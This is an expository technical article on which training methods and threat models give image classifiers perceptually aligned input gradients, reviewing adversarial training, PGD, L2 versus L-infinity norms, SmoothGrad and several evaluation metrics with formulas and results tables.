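# Which Training Methods and Threat Models Produce Perceptually Aligned Gradients

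## What are perceptually aligned gradients?

Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients of an image classifier that a person can recognise as related to the object in the picture or to one of the classes the network sorts pictures into. A neural network classifier is a differentiable formula, so one can calculate how its output or training loss would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter. The input gradient is the list of these rates of change for every pixel. It has as many entries as the image, so it can be displayed as one.

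The gradient of a standard model, meaning a classifier trained on clean images with no measure for robustness, looks like static. The gradient of an adversarially trained model, whose training images carried small worst-case distortions, shows edges and parts of the object. Both models are trained only to label images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the two kinds of gradient for handwritten digits and photographs, with the gradients only clipped and rescaled for display. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows the same effect on faces, where the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours.

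### Loss gradients and class gradients

Two different derivatives go by the name of input gradient. Write $x$ for the image, a vector of $d$ numbers (150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels). The network turns $x$ into one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The class gradient for class $c$ is $\nabla_x z_c$, the derivative of that one score. The loss gradient is the derivative of the training loss, usually the cross-entropy $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Differentiating gives the relation between them:

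$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i p_i \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y.$$

The loss gradient is thus the probability-weighted average of all the class gradients, minus the gradient of the correct class. With two classes, of which class 1 is correct, it reduces to $p_2(\nabla_x z_2 - \nabla_x z_1)$. When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, the loss gradient almost vanishes, but the class gradients need not. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes all the class gradients but leaves the probabilities and the loss gradient unchanged. A class gradient can therefore contain a pattern that has no effect on the decision. The pictures of Tsipras and colleagues show loss gradients, while much of the work on explaining classifiers shows class gradients.

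The noise in a standard model's gradient may come from derivatives that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in a straight line from one photograph to a copy that looked identical to people, and plotted the derivative for a single pixel along the way. The derivative swung sharply, although the network classified the image correctly at every point. Ordinary training does not push derivatives to vary smoothly, so they saw no reason to expect smoothness. They left open whether the noise is meaningless or accurately shows scattered pixels that drive the network's decision. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that attackers use these raw gradients to fool networks, so smoothing them for display may hide a real weakness. This seems right as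 far as it goes, because if changing an image along the noisy gradient changes the prediction, the network is sensitive to that noise, however little it means to a person.

### Threat models, adversarial training and PGD

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but changed in such a way that the network gives a different one. To study these examples one needs a threat model, the set $\Delta$ of changes that an attacker may make. Ideally $\Delta$ would hold every change that leaves a human observer's answer alone. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, note that nobody can define this set rigorously, which is why researchers fall back on balls:

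$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}, \qquad p = 2 \text{ or } \infty.$$

The radius $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The two norms allow different perturbations. CIFAR-10, for example, consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values per image. On a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.314 lets an attacker change one value by 80 of the 255 brightness levels, or all of them by about 1.4 levels each. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 levels.

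Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst change within the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is training against that attack. No formula solves the inner problem for a deep network, so one approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an L-infinity ball goes as follows:

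1. Start from a random point in the ball around the image.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient, so that the loss rises.
4. Project back into the ball: wherever a value has drifted more than $\epsilon$ from the original, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

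For an L2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of 2 brightness levels with an L-infinity budget of 8, then updated the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. By Danskin's theorem, this update lowers the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Real networks meet neither condition, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share it classified correctly under attack, was 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack and budget are reported with it.

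The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a variant that requires less computation because it takes only one full-length step. Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget is large, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to them and is not robust to PGD.

The min-max problem has no requirement for how a gradient should look, but a toy problem from Tsipras and colleagues, devised to prove that robustness can reduce accuracy, suggests why adversarial training might change its appearance. The label is +1 or −1. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are almost pure noise, each with variance 1 and a mean shifted by only 0.04 towards the label. Together, the weak features predict the label more than 99% of the time, so a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way relies on them. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector,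 which in this case is spread thinly over thousands of features. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 can reverse the shifts in the means and reduce this classifier's accuracy to below 1%. Adversarial training puts the weight on the one strong feature, so accuracy is 95% with or without the attack and the gradient has a single entry that stands out. This example offers an intuition but proves nothing about photographs, because pixels are not independent features and deep networks are not linear.

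### Three phenomena under one name

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) distinguishes three slightly different meanings that researchers had been giving the term.

They call one *perceptual alignment* in the narrow sense. It means that a single gradient, computed on a real image, highlights features that a person finds relevant and leaves out distractors such as an uninformative background. The loss-gradient pictures of Tsipras and colleagues are examples.

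*Generative capabilities* are a separate property. To test for them, one picks a target class and changes an image step by step along the gradient that favours that class, far beyond the budget used in training, which produces a large-perturbation image. For one set of these images, Tsipras and colleagues allowed an L2 distance of 40 on a network trained with a budget of 1, though they increased the loss to move away from the correct class and did not name a target. A standard model yields a grainy version of the starting image, and a robust one yields something that resembles another class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) built an image-synthesis toolkit on this method in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They drew a blurry seed from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the images of a class, ran PGD towards that class, and got recognisable images from a network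 that was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The same procedure filled in missing regions and turned sketches into photograph-like images.

These pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on the Inception Score (259 to 233), which rewards images that another trained network classifies confidently. They scored much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 to 7.4, where lower is better), which compares generated images with real ones. Santurkar and colleagues gave the likely reason for this mismatch: their pictures are in essence adversarial examples, which tend to carry over to other networks, including the one that does the scoring. The method also depends on what the classifier has learned. If the task is easy, such as telling horses from zebras, a network may rely on the background, and the gradient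 then changes the background.

The remaining phenomenon is *SmoothGrad interpretability*, after the method of Smilkov and colleagues. One adds Gaussian noise to the image, computes the class gradient, repeats this for perhaps 50 noisy copies, and averages:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x z_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The average looks far cleaner than any single gradient in it, even for a network not trained to be robust. Because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, $\hat{M}_c$ estimates the gradient of the class score averaged over noisy copies of the image. Averaging a network's outputs in this way at prediction time is called randomized smoothing, a recognised method for making classifiers robust.

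According to Srinivas and colleagues, the term comes from Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, who used it for the generative effect, in which an image comes to resemble a target class when it is changed by following the gradient of that class's score. Srinivas and colleagues place Ganz and colleagues with the narrow sense, which is only partly right. Ganz and colleagues do define the term by gradients that carry meaning for a person, but they test for the generative effect. They regard the trait as qualitative, with no accepted measure, and decide whether a model has it by making large-perturbation images towards a target class and inspecting them.

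The three procedures use gradients from different places, so a model could in principle pass one test and fail another. A displayed gradient is taken at a single photograph. A large-perturbation image sums many gradients, most of them taken well outside the region that training covered, so a weak but steady signal could build up even if every single gradient looked noisy. An averaged gradient describes a neighbourhood. Two papers that reach different conclusions about whether a training method "gives aligned gradients" may therefore have used different tests.

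### How the question arose

In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues observed that training on noisy images sharpens a network's gradients, and suggested that penalizing the size of the derivatives might do the same. Ross and Doshi-Velez tried this later that year by adding the squared length of the loss gradient to the training loss, an idea that goes back to Drucker and LeCun in 1992. They reported more readable gradients on digits and characters. The adversarially trained networks they used for comparison had gradients only slightly more interpretable than those of standard models, whereas Tsipras and colleagues reported a striking effect from adversarial training a year later. Weak robustness could explain the difference. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained against one-step FGSM examples with a large budget of 0.3, much the setting in which Mądry and colleagues found no resistance to PGD, so their networks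 were probably not very robust. Knowing that a network was adversarially trained is therefore not enough to predict what its gradients will look like.

Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments as "only exploratory", but they suggested that because people ignore small pixel changes, a network that has learned to ignore them too should rely on features closer to those people use. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) developed this view in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They showed that changing an image to maximise even a single unit in the last hidden layer of a robust network produces recognisable patterns. All of that work used adversarial training. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) claimed more broadly that any highly robust network has readable gradients. Kaur and colleagues treated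 this as an open question, tested it on randomized smoothing, and found the generative effect there too. Ganz and colleagues tested the reverse by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images, and found that the networks became robust.

The link is now a working assumption. For instance, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) bases its measure of distance between images on adversarially trained networks because their gradients are supposed to be aligned.

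How far we can rely on that assumption depends on what produces the effect. Adversarial training combines several ingredients: a search for worst-case perturbations, a norm, a budget, training on distorted images, and a loss that changes less around each training example. Some of these may be necessary for clean gradients, some may be sufficient in an otherwise standard network, and others may change only how the gradient looks, not the classifier. Averaging a network's gradients, as SmoothGrad does, changes only the picture if the original network still makes the predictions, but the clean picture is the classifier's true gradient if the averaged outputs are used to predict. The experiments on norms, budgets, noise, penalties and architectures provide evidence about which ingredients fall into each group.

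## How can one tell whether a model has them?

There is no agreed test for perceptually aligned gradients, so researchers either inspect images or compute a metric meant to track what a person would see. Images can make a network's gradients look better aligned than they are, and each metric emphasises a slightly different property of the gradient.

### Displaying the gradient

The simplest test is to display the gradient as an image. Its values must first be adjusted, because some can be negative and a few extreme ones would make the rest look uniformly grey. Tsipras and colleagues clipped the gradients of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks to within three standard deviations of the mean, then rescaled them to between 0 and 1. For handwritten digits, they coloured positive values blue and negative ones red.

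Rescaling gives every gradient picture about the same contrast, which hides the gradient's size, and that size can differ greatly between networks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compares two networks with the same design, Swin-B, a transformer that processes an image in patches. The absolute values of the loss gradient's entries added up to 3,892 on average in the standard network and 37 in the adversarially trained one. The paper also rescales its pictures, but it prints the sum beside each one.

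A clean picture may also depend little on the network. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reviews experiments in which other researchers randomised a network's weights or its training labels and found that several popular explanation methods still produced the same kind of picture. One of these methods multiplies the gradient by the image, so the object can appear regardless of what the network has learned. Plain input gradients passed these checks, which is a good reason to display them with as little processing as possible.

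### Large-perturbation images and human judges

Large-perturbation images are easier to judge by eye than gradients because they depict something. Tsipras and colleagues also blended such images with the original photographs and got plausible transitions from one class to another. They took this as some evidence against gradient masking. If following the gradient turns a picture of one class into a picture of another, the network's robustness is less likely to come from gradients that are useless to an attacker.

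The experimenter, however, chooses the starting image, the target, the distance and the number of steps. A starting photograph already has realistic texture. The blurry seeds that Santurkar and colleagues used had the typical colours and layout of the class before the network changed them.

Following a robust network's gradients does not always produce an image people recognise. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which Golan and colleagues used gradients to synthesise small images that two networks classified differently. People tended to agree with the robust network's classification when the other network was standard, but when both were robust, people often could not recognise the images at all.

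Reznik and colleagues repeated the contest on ImageNet without gradients. They searched the inputs of the image generator BigGAN for pictures that two adversarially trained networks labelled differently, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, giving ten judgements for each of 1,008 pictures. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, while the four networks predicted it 48.6 to 51.3% of the time.

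The networks' average agreement with participants has to be about 50%, because the two networks used to make each picture give opposite answers and exactly one of them agrees with any given participant. The result is therefore less damning than it looks. A more informative result comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These results concern categories, not gradients, but they limit what one can conclude from a convincing large-perturbation image. A network may capture roughly what a lion looks like and still place the boundary between lions and other things differently from people.

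A more direct test would compare gradients with the parts of an image that people consider important. Human judgements of salient features already exist for ImageNet, and Fel and colleagues used them to train networks towards human visual strategies, according to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025). Other recent measures of human alignment do not use gradients. In one comparison, for example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) correlates 20 observers' ratings of a surface's glossiness with the glossiness inferred from a network's internal representation.

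### Similarity to the score

Srinivas and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a reference gradient, which ideally would be that of the best possible classifier. Suppose one knew the density $p(x \mid i)$ of the images in every class $i$, and all classes were equally common. The ideal classifier would then be

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)},$$

and taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

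$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j).$$

Apart from the sign, this is the earlier formula for the loss gradient, with log-densities in place of logits. If a network's logits were the log-densities of the classes, each class gradient would be exactly the score of that class, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$. Classification training does not force the logits to take this form, because adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Srinivas and colleagues make the weaker claim that the score and the ideal gradient both point along the set of realistic images, so the score can stand in for the ideal gradient. They acknowledge that this is only an approximation.

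A diffusion model provides the score. Its denoiser $D(x, \sigma)$ takes an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and estimates the clean image. If $p(x, \sigma)$ is the density of images with that much noise, then

$$\nabla_x \log p(x, \sigma) = \frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The numerator points from the given image towards a more probable one. Srinivas and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10 and $\sigma = 1.2$ on ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. They then treated the network's gradient and the score as two pictures and compared them with LPIPS, which passes both through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and measures how similar the activations are.

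This measure has several weaknesses. The score covers everything that makes an image realistic, including the background, whereas the subtraction in the ideal gradient removes whatever the classes have in common. The reference also changes with $\sigma$. LPIPS matches human judgements of photographs well, but gradients are not photographs, and it might rate two of them as similar merely because both are smooth. Srinivas and colleagues did check the measure by looking at the gradients: those with high similarity looked aligned, and those from networks with too little or too much robustness did not, so the measure still relies partly on visual judgement.

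*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) offers some support for using a generative model as the reference. On one task, the values the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 assigned to pictures correlated at 0.825 with human judgements of how natural they looked. But each picture received only a single value, and two functions can have similar values at the same points and very different gradients.

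### Alignment with the image itself

Etmann and colleagues, in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a measure that needs no generative model. If $g$ is the class gradient of the predicted class, the alignment is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\varphi|,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the image and the gradient, both taken as vectors.

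The formula comes from a linear classifier that outputs the sign of $x \cdot g$, +1 or −1. To flip the output, an attacker must shift this product by at least $|x \cdot g|$. A change to $x$ of length $r$ shifts it by at most $r\|g\|$, when the change lies along $g$. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore $|x \cdot g| / \|g\|$, which equals the alignment. For this classifier, an image of a given length can be far from the boundary only if the gradient resembles the image or its negative.

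An offset breaks the equality. If the classifier uses the sign of $x \cdot g + b$, the distance becomes $|x \cdot g + b| / \|g\|$, and a large $b$ can keep an image far from the boundary even when the gradient is at right angles to it. Neural networks have many such offsets, called biases. Without them, most networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have the property that doubling the image doubles every logit. In that case the alignment still equals the distance to the boundary as estimated from the local slope, provided that $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the predicted class and its nearest rival. With biases, Etmann and colleagues could prove only an upper bound:

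$$\text{estimated distance} \le \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|},$$

where $\beta$ is the part of the difference between the two logits that comes from the biases.

They tested the relation on 16 networks for MNIST digits and a further series for ImageNet, trained with gradient penalties of varying strength. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary, and the alignment term grew from under 55% to almost 85% of the bound, so the more robust networks behaved more like the linear example. Within any one network, though, alignment and distance were not visibly correlated across images. The product $x \cdot g$ was centred near zero, and its absolute value grew because the values spread out in both directions. On MNIST, alignment and distance were correlated across images, but the median alignment levelled off in the most robust networks as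 the biases gained influence. For photographs, the measure can therefore describe a network on average but gives little information about a particular picture.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of what a person sees in a gradient. It depends on how the image is encoded, including its colour space and any shift in the pixel values. Pixel values are zero where an MNIST image is black, so the gradient there adds nothing to the inner product, even if the network relies on the absence of ink. In an extreme case, an image has pixel values between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the gradient has the same value everywhere. The cosine is 0.89, although the gradient would display as a blank square.

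### Correlation with edges

Robust gradients often look like line drawings, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by comparing gradients with image edges. They made a saliency map by taking the largest absolute value of the class gradient among the three colour channels at each pixel. For the edge map, they applied Sobel filters, which estimate how quickly the image changes horizontally and vertically, and added the squares of the two results. They then correlated the logarithms of the two maps and averaged the correlation over 10,000 ImageNet images. They repeated this with the loss gradient for four Swin-B networks. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

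| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Edge correlation, class gradient | Edge correlation, loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.1% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Matching edges only | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 | +0.39 |

The standard network has a clearly negative correlation, so its gradient is larger in flat regions than along edges, even though it looks like evenly scattered noise.

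The measure does not rank the other three networks by robustness. The one with the highest correlation is the least robust by a wide margin, and the two with equal correlations differ by 4.5 percentage points in robust accuracy. The edge-matching network has an advantage in this test because its training loss rewarded class gradients pointing in the same direction as the edge map. Its correlation drops to +0.39 on the loss gradient, which that training did not target.

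Part of the explanation is that the measure ignores the gradient's size. Multiplying a gradient by 100 adds a constant to its logarithm, which doesn't change the correlation. But size matters a great deal to an attacker, because for a small L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, the loss can rise by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The edge map also contains the edges of irrelevant objects, so a gradient confined to the right object gets a lower correlation than it should.

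### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

The measures so far compare a gradient with something that looks right. Shah and colleagues asked whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that carry information about the label. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the class gradient for the predicted class.
2. Make one copy of the data set that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of the pixels and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent, with zeros elsewhere.
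3. Train a new network on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means the pixels with large gradients are more informative, and a random ranking gives zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on images with many missing pixels and might fail on them for that reason alone.

Standard ResNets, a common type of image classifier, had negative results on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever $k$ was below 40, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained ResNets had positive results with both L2 and L-infinity training. However, a small, fully connected standard network also passed on photographs of house numbers, and a similar one did about as well as chance on pictures of clothing.

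The test can mislead, because the new networks may use information that the original one ignored. The pattern of holes can also reveal the label, because it depends on the original network's prediction. Shah and colleagues therefore built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which decides the class, and the other contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

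Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, the standard gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of feature leakage for a simplified data set in which the signal appears in one of several allowed positions. A very wide network with one hidden layer that separates the classes by the largest possible margin can have a gradient of equal size at every allowed position and zero elsewhere. In this example, what looks like noise in the gradient correctly describes how the network would react if the signal appeared somewhere else, but the gradient does not locate the signal in the image at hand.

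In a related check, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter A to MNIST digits as a distractor, then measured how sensitive networks were to noise on either the digit or the letter. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this gap was much wider in the robust network.

### Where the tests disagree

These tests can contradict each other on BlockMNIST. A network whose gradient shows only the digit would pass Shah and colleagues' test, but its edge correlation would suffer because the gradient leaves out the patch's many edges. The LPIPS comparison may also count against it, because the score has to reflect the patch, which every realistic BlockMNIST image contains. Nobody seems to have run these comparisons, but the conflict follows from the definitions.

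Etmann and colleagues' alignment measure can disagree with both visual inspection and edge correlation, as it does for the blank gradient. The result of a single test can also depend on which derivative is used. The edge-matching Swin-B has a higher edge correlation than the adversarially trained Swin-B on the class gradient, but a lower one on the loss gradient.

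## Does the norm used in adversarial training matter?

Adversarial training can produce perceptually aligned gradients with either of the two usual norms, L2 and L-infinity, but the norm affects how evenly the gradient spreads over the pixels. L2 training has also done better than L-infinity training in the few direct comparisons of large-perturbation images, though the tests may be biased towards L2.

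Tsipras and colleagues trained networks with both the L2 and L-infinity norms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet labelled by broad animal groups such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives the budgets for training and for their large-perturbation images, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The numbers in brackets are the largest L2 change that each L-infinity budget allows.

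| Data set | Norm | Training budget | Picture budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.3 (8.4) | 0.3 (8.4) |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 4/255 (0.87) | 0.125 (6.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | L-infinity | 0.005 (1.94) | 0.25 (97) |
| Restricted ImageNet | L2 | 1 | 40 |

For their main set of images, Tsipras and colleagues gave every network for a data set the same L2 budget, so only the training differed. Networks trained with either L-infinity or L2 adversaries produced images with recognisable features of another class. Tsipras and colleagues also made one set of images within L-infinity balls and another within L2 balls. The evidence is only visual, with no scores or human ratings, so it shows that both norms can produce the effect but not that they do so equally well.

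The L-infinity pictures for MNIST are a weaker test than the rest because they were made with a perturbation budget no larger than the one used in training. The L-infinity network still classified 89.9% of test digits correctly under an attack of that size, so most of its pictures cannot have changed class. L-infinity networks on MNIST are also prone to gradient masking.

### Comparing L2 and L-infinity budgets

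If an attacker changes all $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$, the change reaches a corner of the L-infinity ball, and its L2 length is

$$\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + \dots + \epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the corners of an L∞ ball with a budget of 4/255 are at an L2 distance of 0.87 from the image. For a 224-by-224 image, which has 150,528 values, a budget of 0.005 gives a distance of 1.94. A random point in the ball is typically about 58% as far from the image as a corner is. A full FGSM step reaches a corner unless some pixels hit black or white first, so the corner distance is a reasonable guide to the size of the changes that attacks find.

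By this measure, the L-infinity networks of Tsipras and colleagues trained on perturbations 5.6 times as long as those used for the L2 networks on MNIST, 2.8 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 times as long on Restricted ImageNet. The effect on standard networks also suggests that the L-infinity attacks were stronger. On MNIST, the L-infinity attack reduced a standard network's accuracy to 0%, while the L2 attack left it at 56.4%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.08% and 8.8%. Any difference between the two kinds of robust network could therefore come from perturbation size as well as the norm.

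Corner length, the L2 distance from the center of an L-infinity ball to its corners, only partly converts between the two norms. The L2 ball of radius 0.314 allows a single value to change by up to 0.314, while the L-infinity ball of radius 4/255 allows only about 0.016, yet the corners of the L-infinity ball lie far outside the L2 ball. An L-infinity ball contains an L2 ball only if its radius is at least as large, so training with a small L-infinity budget does not cover large changes concentrated in a few values.

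The conversion can also reveal a weak attack. On CIFAR-10, an L2 ball of radius 320/255 (about 1.25) contains the whole L-infinity ball of radius 4/255, so the strongest L2 attack must reduce accuracy at least as much as the strongest L-infinity attack. But in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, the standard network kept 3.3% accuracy under the L2 attack and only 0.08% under the L-infinity attack. PGD had evidently missed some of the worst L2 perturbations.

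### What each norm penalises

Calculus gives a reason to expect different gradients from the two norms. Let $g$ be the loss gradient at an image. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by roughly $\delta \cdot g$, so the worst loss in an L-p ball is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. In an L-infinity ball, the attacker changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, so the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute entries. In an L2 ball, the best change is along the gradient, and the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the gradient's L2 norm. In an L1 ball, where the absolute changes may add up to at most $\epsilon$, the attacker puts the whole change into the pixel with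 the largest absolute derivative.

Two gradients with four entries each and the same L2 norm show the difference:

| Training norm | Norm of the gradient that training penalises | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.458, 0.458, 0.458, 0.458) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1 | 1.20 | 1.83 |
| L2 | L2 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| L1 | L-infinity | 0.90 | 0.458 |

L-infinity training therefore favours the concentrated gradient, L1 training favours the even one, and L2 training favours neither. Randomly rearranging a gradient's pixels leaves all three penalties unchanged, so the derivation can explain why a gradient is sparse but not why its large entries fall on an object.

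For linear classifiers, the result for L-infinity training is exact. Tsipras and colleagues show that with labels $y = \pm 1$, a weight vector $w$ and the hinge loss (a loss that is zero once an example is on the correct side by a set margin), the loss under attack is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - y\, w \cdot x + \epsilon \|w\|_1).$$

With an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, increasing a weight's magnitude by a small amount adds $\epsilon$ times that amount to the penalty, even if the weight is almost zero. If a pixel is too weakly predictive to reduce the loss by more than this, its weight goes to zero. The L2 norm has no such threshold unless all the weights are zero, because its slope with respect to $w_i$ is $w_i / \|w\|_2$, which shrinks with the weight. Tsipras and colleagues observed the L-infinity effect in a linear classifier for the digits 5 and 7. The absolute weights summed to 41.1 after standard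 training and 13.7 after adversarial training with a budget of 0.2, which gave no weight to pixels weakly correlated with the label.

The result of the toy problem from the introduction, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, depends on the norm. An L-infinity attacker could reverse the weak features by changing each one by 0.08, which adds up to an L2 length of 8. Suppose the attacker instead has an L2 budget of 1.5. A classifier that spreads a weight vector of length 1 evenly over the weak features has an average margin of 4 with a standard deviation of 1. The attack lowers that margin by only 1.5, so accuracy stays at about 99.4%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is always wrong, because the attacker can reverse its value of +1 or −1. L2 training would therefore leave the gradient spread over thousands of features. So robustness in general does not force a linear classifier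 to drop weak features, even in an example built to show that it does.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) extends the dual-norm argument to other penalties and bounds its error. If the loss gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ times the L2 distance moved, the linear approximation is off by at most $\lambda \epsilon^2 / 2$ for an L2 ball. For an L-infinity ball, whose corners are $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the center, the same reasoning gives $\lambda \epsilon^2 d / 2$. With thousands of pixels, the L-infinity bound is weak unless $\epsilon$ is tiny or the loss is very smooth.

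The penalty also applies only to the loss gradient, so the argument gives no reason to expect adversarial training to remove a pattern that all the class gradients share.

### Does L-infinity training make gradients sparser?

Gong and colleagues tested the prediction on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with EfficientNet classifiers. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all entries have the same absolute value and approaches 100% when a few entries dominate. For example, the gradient (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a Gini index of 50%. They also ran DiffROAR, where a higher score means pixels with large gradients are more informative.

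The paper also tests two threat models other than L-infinity. The first limits the L2 norm of the change within each patch of the image. Training against it penalises the sum of the gradient's L2 norms over the patches, so a few whole patches should stand out instead of scattered pixels. The second replaces the fixed limit on perturbation size with a penalty that is zero up to a threshold and increasingly steep beyond it. Training against it penalises a mixture of the gradient's L1 norm and its squared L2 norm, known as the elastic net.

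| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.5% | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| L-infinity, 0.01 | 56.7% | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| L-infinity, 0.05 | 62.0% | 2.12% | 84.1% |
| L-infinity, 0.10 | 65.5% | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Patches, 0.10 | 50.1% | 2.57% | 86.8% |
| Patches, 1.00 | 52.7% | 0.40% | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, 0.01 and 0.05 | 57.4% | 3.24% | 87.7% |

L-infinity training increased gradient sparsity, as predicted. But the sparsest gradients scored barely higher on DiffROAR than the standard network's, so greater sparsity did not make the large entries more informative. The elastic net did best on DiffROAR, though its lead over the network with the mildest L-infinity training was small and other elastic-net settings did worse. The comparison included no network trained with plain L2, so the main contrast between the norms remains untested.

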